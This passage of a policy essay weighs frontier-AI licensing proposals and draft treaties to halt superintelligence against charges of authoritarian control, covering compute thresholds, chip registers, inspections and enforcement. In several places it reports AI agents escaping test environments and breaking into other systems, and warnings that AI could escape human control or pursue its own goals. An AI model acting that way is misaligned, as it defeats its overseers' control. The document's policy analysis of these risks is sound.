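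| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who receives the weights |
| Severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks, banned uses and strict monitoring |
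| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

A licence to deploy would work like approval of a medicine. A company would have to show that it met the standards before releasing a model widely. A licence to develop would come earlier and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began. Approval at the research stage is less common, but the paper gives two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

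Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose an excessive burden.

### How a compute threshold selects developers

A developer needs to know before training whether the law applies, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The law could instead use a compute threshold, because companies plan compute in advance and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The proposal would, for example, exempt every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (FLOP). That much compute cost roughly $100 million or more in 2023.

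A powerful gaming computer that performs 50 trillion useful operations a second would need more than 60,000 years to reach the threshold. Such a rule would leave out hobbyists, nearly all universities and most start-ups.

The threshold would become less effective as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and escape the rule. The proposal suggests lowering the threshold by a formula. It also describes a loophole in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and another trains it further. One option it discusses for closing the loophole is to set minimum requirements for openly released models that used a tenth or a hundredth as much compute. At 2023 prices, training with a hundredth of the threshold compute would cost about $1 million.

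Both repairs would bring smaller developers under the law, which gives some support to critics who fear that its scope will gradually expand. The paper warns of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually add to the list of dangerous abilities, and suggests that legislatures tell regulators which factors to consider. It also accepts that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. Whether Bostrom's argument leads to mass surveillance also depends on the number of actors.

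### Does the plan amount to totalitarianism?

Chau, in From the New World, calls the three problems synonyms for freedom. He describes unexpected capabilities as innovation, the difficulty of controlling released models as people's ability to build on them, and proliferation as the right to share software. He is right that the dangerous properties are also the useful ones. Anderljung and colleagues agree, calling open release an important public good and acknowledging that nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders good uses. But admitting that these useful properties are also dangerous does not make someone an enemy of freedom.

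Chau's best textual point is that the word "possibility" extends the definition to models that *could* have dangerous abilities, so a regulator could act without showing that a model had harmed anyone. That leaves a lot to officials' judgment, although a compute threshold would limit whom they could regulate.

Chau misreads several other parts of the paper. He claims that it openly advocates regulatory capture, but "Frontier AI Regulation" lists capture as a danger and suggests remedies such as a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. He takes its warning about cyberattacks to mean that hackers will spoil people's AI systems, when the paper warns that AI could help attackers find and exploit flaws in other software. He also says that all the harms it describes are hypothetical. This is largely true of AI that evades human control, where the paper admits that the trend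 is unclear. For chemical weapons, however, it cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery system proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known weapons. Chau could have answered that this was a specialised system, which the paper's definition of frontier AI excludes.

The paper doesn't argue that preventing catastrophe requires total control. It raises the concern that "corrupt or authoritarian regimes" could abuse the power to restrict AI, and asks what checks and balances would prevent this. It doesn't answer the question or say which agency should hold the power. This is a serious gap, because a licence is a much greater threat to liberty if no court can overrule the agency that grants it.

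The plan comes closest to censorship in its concern with persuasive disinformation. An agency that could withhold a licence on this ground might have to decide which political claims were false. Andreessen had warned of something similar in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his investment firm, a16z, in June 2023, a month before the licensing paper. He argues that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability": once a system exists for suppressing the worst content on social media, officials and activists demand more and more suppression.

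History does not support the claim of inevitability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also oppose licensing, describe two reversals in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and put a programmer under criminal investigation for releasing some, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. In both cases officials sought too much power, and institutions were able to push them back. A legislature could also avoid much of the problem by leaving disinformation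 out of a licensing law.

### Who would gain power?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher at fast.ai, makes a different case against licensing. He fears that it would concentrate power in private hands. He had already argued, with Lazar and Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that the greatest risks from technology come from the people who control it.

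He starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm. The only way to guarantee that the public cannot misuse it is to withhold the model itself and offer only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's employees would still have the full model and could study it, adapt it and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. If AI became as powerful as advocates of licensing fear, this small group could dominate everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate it. A licensing board that decided who could join the group would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

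Howard's claim that the licensing paper fails to address this imbalance is not quite right. Anderljung and colleagues, who thank Howard for his feedback, name the centralisation of power as a risk. They recommend wide access to low-risk systems and action against abuses of market dominance. But wide access to low-risk systems would not help with Howard's concern, which is about access to the most powerful ones.

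Howard says that outsiders would steal the models or spend about $100 million to train their own, which he thinks even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. If so many organisations could catch up, a handful of companies would not keep their monopoly, which is a problem for his argument. A strict licensing board might preserve the monopoly by refusing newcomers, so the danger depends heavily on how easily a qualified newcomer could get a licence.

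Andreessen explains why newcomers might struggle by using the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the American prohibition of alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) account of his essay, the Baptists of AI spread a moral panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but, he says, left them much larger. The banks' growth alone does not show that the law caused it.

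This suspicion has some basis, because eight of the paper's 24 authors gave an affiliation with an AI developer or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. Licensing could benefit such companies. If compliance cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up that had raised $150 million to train one frontier model might have to give up. The paper also proposes subsidies for smaller organisations, which is evidence against the idea that its authors wanted a cartel, though a legislature might introduce licensing without the subsidies.

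Andreessen accepts that questioning motives is not enough. On the danger itself, he argues that AI is mathematics and code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he asks what test could prove the believers wrong. This addresses the fear that AI will develop aims of its own, but not the fear that a terrorist will use AI to make a weapon. He was reacting to what he saw as a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. Later that year, Andreessen began his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a list of familiar fears about technology under the heading "Lies".

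Some people in the AI safety community make a more careful criticism. They argue that the community is structurally inclined to seek power, meaning that its usual strategies increase its influence whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks positions in government, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to keep research and model weights from spreading. Its members feel great urgency and tend to judge actions by their results, so gaining influence often seems sensible to them. Outsiders cannot easily tell this from ambition, and they resist. The critics recommend informing the public and creating safeguards against concentrated power, and they warn against believing that it is one's job to make sure everything goes well. Others in the community have replied that it should become better at winning power struggles, which is unlikely to reassure outsiders.

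This criticism applies to the licensing plan, which would limit the release of models and give AI safety experts an official role. It also applies to the large AI companies, which would keep their power if nobody regulated them.

### Could the rules stay narrow?

Howard believes that enforcing a compute threshold would lead to surveillance of ordinary people. Gamers own the same kind of chips that AI companies use, and volunteers could connect their computers over the internet to train a model together. He quotes Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of the licensing paper, who had written elsewhere that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard concludes that the compliance the paper calls for would nevertheless require global surveillance of all computers and the bombing of data centres.

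This is less urgent than it sounds. A million of the gaming computers described above would need at least 23 days to perform 10^26 operations, and in practice much longer, because home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Officials could notice a project with a million volunteers without searching anyone's home. Anderljung and colleagues do not claim that their plan would catch every violation. They propose audits, fines and licences for companies, and no monitoring of personal computers.

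Falling costs are a bigger problem for licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor group licensing with export controls and bans on open models as "nonproliferation", the attempt to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of doing so. As training needs less equipment, inspecting data centres becomes less practical, so a government determined to keep the limits would need "increasingly draconian measures".

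Some people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously agree. Like Thierer, they reject the comparison with uranium, and they add that a government can control nuclear fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. Nobody knows how to detect dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting everyone else's privacy. An elected leader who controlled the world's supply of compute could use it to stay in office permanently, so strict controls might bring about the lasting tyranny that Caplan feared. These critics still accept some export controls and identity checks on customers.

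These objections are stronger against worldwide chip control than against a licence for training runs that cost $100 million. Under the licensing plan, regulators would need to know how much compute a developer uses in training, but they would not need to inspect every task on every chip. Once dangerous models became cheap to train, a government would have to choose between broader surveillance and the change of approach that the paper recommends.

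### Regulating use, release or resilience

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He writes that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it cannot harm anyone until somebody connects it to something. He would therefore have the law hold people responsible for harmful applications. Operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some kinds of connection would require safety checks and audits in advance. If terrorists could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which is a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

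Anderljung and colleagues welcome this kind of protection and want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. But they object that development and use overlap. A company runs its model during testing and may use it internally for months before release, and someone can steal it at any point. Punishing users afterwards also does little to stop criminals and hostile governments.

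Howard later revised his terms. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes release (giving someone the model's weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them). Deployment can happen entirely inside the company that trained the model. The distinction answers part of the objection, since a law on deployment could cover a company's internal use while leaving researchers free to publish. Such a law would not cover theft or help after a developer published a dangerous model.

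The disagreement about publishing model weights is partly about which mistakes people could correct. Howard fears that a licensing system might be impossible to undo, and he expects defenders to benefit most when everyone has the best tools. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

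Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative, resilience, which means preparing society to prevent attacks from succeeding and to recover from those that do. They compare reliance on a few approved models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single flaw could expose a huge number of computers to the same worm. If secrecy or safety training fails, a country that has concentrated on licensing may have few other defences. Bioterrorists still need materials and equipment, so controls on those help whether the attackers learned their methods from AI, a book or a website.

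They add an argument about legitimacy, writing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, but estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. This is a better objection than Chau's because it applies even if every regulator is honest and every court does its job. Supporters of licensing can answer that people who never agreed to the risk have rights too, and that good statistics on a catastrophe won't exist until one has happened.

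Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the licensing paper less in practice than they appear to. The resilience policies they think useful whatever AI becomes include transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are close to the paper's visibility measures. They differ from the paper mainly over requiring permission to build or release a model, and that dispute depends on what AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that limiting access might be necessary if AI became superintelligent, and that the open releases they favour might make such a system harder to control. They expect AI to spread and change society gradually, as electricity did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects that premise, arguing that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for comparisons with technologies like electricity.

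### Licensing by 2026

No general licence for frontier AI had come into force in the United States by May 2026. When Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject that month, they could report only rumours of a licensing requirement. Federal politicians had not taken concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both sides supported, and the state laws passed since 2023 rely on disclosure instead of licences. Licensing still had advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was abnormal enough to justify rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

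Three proposed signs of an extraordinary intervention are that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The 2023 plan has the first two features but not the third, since it was expected to involve legislation, public comment and regular revision.

By 2026, supporters of licensing also had to account for how quickly competitors catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading developers would delay wide access to a dangerous ability by a few months at most. They accept that such a delay could help defenders, and they consider a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release a fairly mild way to get it. But schools, hospitals and power grids would have to use the time to repair their systems, and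 Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is poor at organising such work.

They ask anyone who wants stronger measures where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model, restrict open models or control researchers' movement between countries. Anderljung and colleagues had given partial answers in 2023. They were willing to require approval for the riskiest models and to delay the open release of dangerous ones, and they proposed no limits on researchers' movement.

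## Treaties to halt the development of superintelligence

Licensing frontier AI assumes that a company could show its model to be safe. People who want a treaty to halt superintelligence think nobody yet knows how to do that, so they would stop the work in every country until somebody does. Their plans are much more open to the charge of authoritarian control than licensing is, because a worldwide halt needs a worldwide authority with some way to deal with governments that refuse.

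### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the idea to a wide audience in TIME magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought a six-month pause was too little. He expected superintelligence built with anything like existing methods to kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

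Yudkowsky added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, which some readers took as a call for nuclear strikes. He explained that he meant the allies should be ready to bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He also defended his bluntness, writing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that an advocate who admits this helps opponents argue that the force required is not justified.

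The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) adapted principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. Two months later four MIRI staff members published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which includes a complete treaty text with 15 articles and a commentary. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate from the nuclear industry, so their case doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty. They also admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement.

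### What the draft would restrict

The draft sets limits on the compute used to train a model:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |

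The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 licensing proposal. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep using those models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Governments would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared buildings. Each government would submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and get approval before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, working efficiently, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster small enough to go unregistered could therefore train a small model but would struggle to reach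 the banned range.

At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun calculations to check that the operator had described them truthfully. The treaty's authorities might also be able to switch chips off remotely. If they suspected a hidden site, the host country would have to admit an inspection team within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The research rules go further than anything in the licensing proposal. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design of faster chips. The technical body would sort such research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In a footnote,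 Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Members would first impose trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans on a state that refused to comply or never signed. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, members could sabotage the state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft permits force only as a last resort and forbids annexation or regime change. A state that attacked would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

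### Who would hold the power

The draft treaty does best on the question of whom it controls, one of the five questions about safety measures. Most of the burden falls on owners of expensive hardware and on one profession, AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Everyone else could keep using existing chatbots.

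The scope of the surveillance is harder to limit. Inspectors would see training code and data, which might include medical or banking records, although the draft requires logs and supervised access. Police looking for small clusters could go through sales records, interview technicians and pose as chip dealers. The treaty would also rely on national spy agencies, including their interception of communications, and it limits them only by general principles of international law. A government that wanted to read everyone's messages could cite the search for hidden AI projects as a reason, though nothing in the treaty calls for this.

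An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would make the decisions. The two countries would appoint the head of the technical body, settle disputes and amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, and their amendments would bind every other country in the treaty. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits alone for 30 days. The draft provides no international court where a company, a researcher or a smaller country could challenge these decisions, although national courts could still rule on national laws.

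Bernard Baruch wanted to end the great powers' veto in 1946, but this draft gives China and the United States a new one. Surprise inspections require the consent of both Council members, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The two could still spy on each other, and each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites. But the treaty would be far stricter for a small country than for the two that do most of the frontier development, where it most needs to be strong.

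A later government would find the treaty very hard to leave, and even if a newly elected parliament voted to do so, the country could not resume developing superintelligence. The treaty has no expiry date. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large computing clusters and its machinery for making advanced chips. After that, it could still be attacked if it appeared to be developing superintelligence.

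Banning AI papers would restrict speech directly. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent, the "born secret" rule of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI papers would affect many more people than the nuclear rule does, and would restrict a science that, unlike bomb design, universities teach openly.

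Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarian control. They concede that rulers could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they think the current course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence that obeys its owners, leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

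This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but much weaker if it is decades away or impossible, because the new powers would then protect people from a dictatorship that was not going to happen. The safeguards also need more detail than a sentence in the commentary, especially control by several countries, since the Council starts with only two. Scher and colleagues point out that the powers are not new, since the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, but this will not reassure someone who fears surveillance.

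### Why an indefinite pause might need ever more control

In a 2023 online debate, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause in AI development would need a lasting and increasingly intrusive world authority. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the participants all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether governments could carry one out, and whether it would help.

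Barnett argues that countries would have an incentive to break a treaty halting AI development. Similarly, governments would collect more tax if they all kept a high minimum rate on capital, but tax havens profit by undercutting the rest. Barnett suggests that a country that kept developing AI while others stopped might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He infers that holding every country to a pause for decades would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join it.

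That government's work would then grow, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose the authorities forbid training above 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year. After t years, the limit that keeps the same capability out of reach is:

10^26 / 3^t

After five years, the limit has to be divided by 243, which lowers it from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^23. If it stayed at 10^26, developers could train models as capable as those that would have needed 243 times as much compute five years earlier.

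Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models. Barnett used an estimate for image recognition, in which computing requirements halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Either average can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut requirements about sevenfold, and the 2024 study came out before companies began selling models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer. The table below therefore uses several rates. Its last column shows when one gaming computer could complete the forbidden training within a year, assuming it performs 50 trillion useful operations a second and such machines never get faster.

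| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after five years | When one gaming computer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | After 16 years |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | After 10 years |
| Fivefold | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | After 7 years |
| Tenfold | 10^21 FLOP | After 5 years |

These rates apply only to training. The price of running a finished model also falls, partly because companies compete and learn to serve models more efficiently, but that rate doesn't belong in the formula. It creates a separate problem, because a limit on training can't stop people from cheaply running a dangerous model they already have copies of.

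Cheaper hardware speeds up the process. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years, it falls fourfold in five years, on top of the 243-fold gain from better methods. A training run that cost $100 million at the start would then cost about $100,000. Authorities that began by monitoring a few companies would have to monitor any small business with a server room.

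Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and he uses Bostrom's freedom tag to show what one might look like. He says that supporters of a pause don't necessarily want this. *AI pause will likely backfire*, another essay from the debate, also warns that enforcing a pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny, itself an existential risk".

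Scher and colleagues accept most of the reasoning. They agree that home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and say it would be wrong to want to. They would therefore ban research into better methods, so that the limit doesn't have to fall and the authorities can leave home computers alone. The draft avoids surveillance of everybody by restricting what one profession may study and publish.

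The success of that exchange depends on how well governments can suppress an idea. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely different approach to AI unnoticed. Barnett expected that stopping such work would require an unprecedented police force and restrict what people normally regard as free speech. He also inferred from an estimate of the human brain's computation that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That is the draft's upper limit, so one good discovery might let a developer do so while staying just within it.

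Barnett would accept a police state as the lesser evil if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence was too abstract to justify one, and he pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. Since then, AI agents have escaped from test environments and broken into other systems (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). These incidents show that developers can lose control of an AI system, but not that a system could defeat humanity.

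He also favoured some regulation, and was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful systems. So a leading critic of the pause was open to a form of the licensing that Chau had called totalitarian about two months earlier.

### Factories, inspectors and deadlines

Defenders of a treaty can reply that AI still depends on hardware that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, many of them in two or three plants. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines those plants need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip before it reached a customer.

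Existing chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies could find clusters of about 10,000 H100s from their buildings, heat and electricity supply. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. One article of the draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find all the clusters it covers, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

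Smugglers have already complicated the task. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have entered China illegally. Gathered in one place, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours. China is also building its own chip industry, so the treaty could eventually lose the advantage of having few suppliers.

David Krueger, who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and now campaigns against superintelligence, has suggested the blunter remedy of ending production of advanced AI chips altogether. This would be less intrusive in one respect, because it is easier to verify that a factory is closed than to check what millions of chips are calculating, and the chips already in use would wear out within several years. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep production going under supervision because existing AI services are useful.

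In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews Krueger and doubts his case. Mattila supports strict controls on nuclear weapons but fears that similar controls on AI would threaten free speech and lead to regulatory capture. He argues that when basic freedoms are at stake, whoever wants to intervene must prove the danger. Krueger answers that companies and countries will hand over their decisions to AI because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. People would still be physically able to switch AI off, he says, but would find it as hard as they now find it to stop burning fossil fuels.

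A free society can live with permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras. None of these inspections turned a country into a dictatorship. These examples support the rules on chips and data centres well, but they do little to support the rules on research, because the inspectors check facilities and materials rather than what people read.

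A pause can also be temporary. If the necessary limit falls threefold each year, it would drop from 10^26 to about 10^25 FLOP over a two-year pause. Sixteen H100s would still need over 20 years to reach it, so the authorities could ignore small clusters and home computers for the whole period. Barnett's objection therefore has little force against a short pause like the one Buterin would accept, though it becomes serious after about a decade.

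Temporary pauses on a technology have sometimes ended quickly and sometimes become permanent. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under guidelines. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors. Barnett expects an AI pause to become permanent, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe and because developers with stockpiled chips might make a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ends.

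Some people replied to him that voters would give up on a pause long before they accepted a police state. That is probably true of most democracies. It makes a pause less threatening to liberty but also less likely to last, and MIRI thinks a pause may have to last for decades.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. They set no deadline, and because the Council acts only by agreement, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force. A treaty that lapsed unless members renewed it would end the ban by default, but it would also make the halt weaker, which is presumably why MIRI didn't propose it.

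### How far the arms-control comparison holds

Much of the draft is based on treaties that worked. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limits low enough that they had to scrap dozens of large warships, which is a precedent for a cap below the existing level. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, and inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site checks in the first few years after it took effect in 1994. This suggests that rival governments can accept intrusive inspections when they fear the weapons more.

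But physics fixes roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb requires, and research will not reduce that amount 243-fold in five years. Nobody has found a similar minimum for the compute needed to make an AI dangerous. Missiles can also be recognized by sight, whereas the same chip can answer a student's question or train a forbidden model, so inspectors need to know what the chip is doing. Scher and colleagues expect that secure devices for checking this remotely would take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would at first need continuous access to the buildings that house the chips.

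Biological weapons are a better comparison for the research rules, because making them depends above all on knowledge and takes only a small laboratory. The comparison is discouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

Nuclear arms control has also succeeded only by a standard that tolerates some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world survived these failures. MIRI assumes it would not survive a single superintelligence, so its draft treaty has to be far stricter than the treaties it imitates, and members would claim a right to attack countries that never agreed to it.

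The commentary defends that right by citing the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. It leaves out the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons that turned out not to exist. The draft lets a member act on "credible evidence" and has the Council review the attack, possibly afterwards. If the attacker sits on the Council, it can veto a finding against itself. A hidden training run would be harder to confirm from outside than a chemical weapons plant, so mistakes like the one in 2003 seem at least as likely.

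The comparison therefore holds well for counting chips and inspecting large buildings, but poorly for suppressing research over decades. A modest treaty could use chip counts and inspections to verify large training runs for a fixed number of years, without trying to police ideas. It would gain time but would not guarantee safety.

### Would rivals join?

Opponents of restraint often argue that if the United States slows down, China will carry on, and a one-party state will own the most powerful technology ever made. In their view, safety advocates would deliver the world to an authoritarian government. The investor Peter Thiel objects instead that treaties to halt superintelligence are a path to a single world state.

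Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused American industry in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, a competitor elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty, but under it officials sent by Beijing would approve American training runs and question American scientists, and people who fear Chinese power have reason to object to that. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay sympathetic to slowing down, says the hardest questions are whether international restraint is feasible and desirable, and is more optimistic about domestic rules.

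Chinese officials take the danger seriously. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that they were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could escape human control. In *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first because superintelligence might be malevolent. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival.

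However, the essay does not call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*, and some readers may treat it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. His impression is that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect human-level AI but not yet superintelligence. Some are also working on AI that improves itself, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to sign a treaty against it. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also dismissed some Western warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

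That suspicion has some basis. The United States announced new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the November summit in Shenzhen, and analysts expected them to strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a register of chips would serve safety or help an opponent choose targets. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) urges governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry.

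Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have nevertheless made some progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, and that the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". After they met again in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. MIRI's timetable begins with a joint declaration and secure lines between officials, and reaches a ban on large training runs only at its third stage. The two governments have taken a few of the early steps, but neither has proposed a limit on training.

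Declarations with wider support have had weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A treaty with such terms would not threaten anyone's liberty or stop anyone from building superintelligence.

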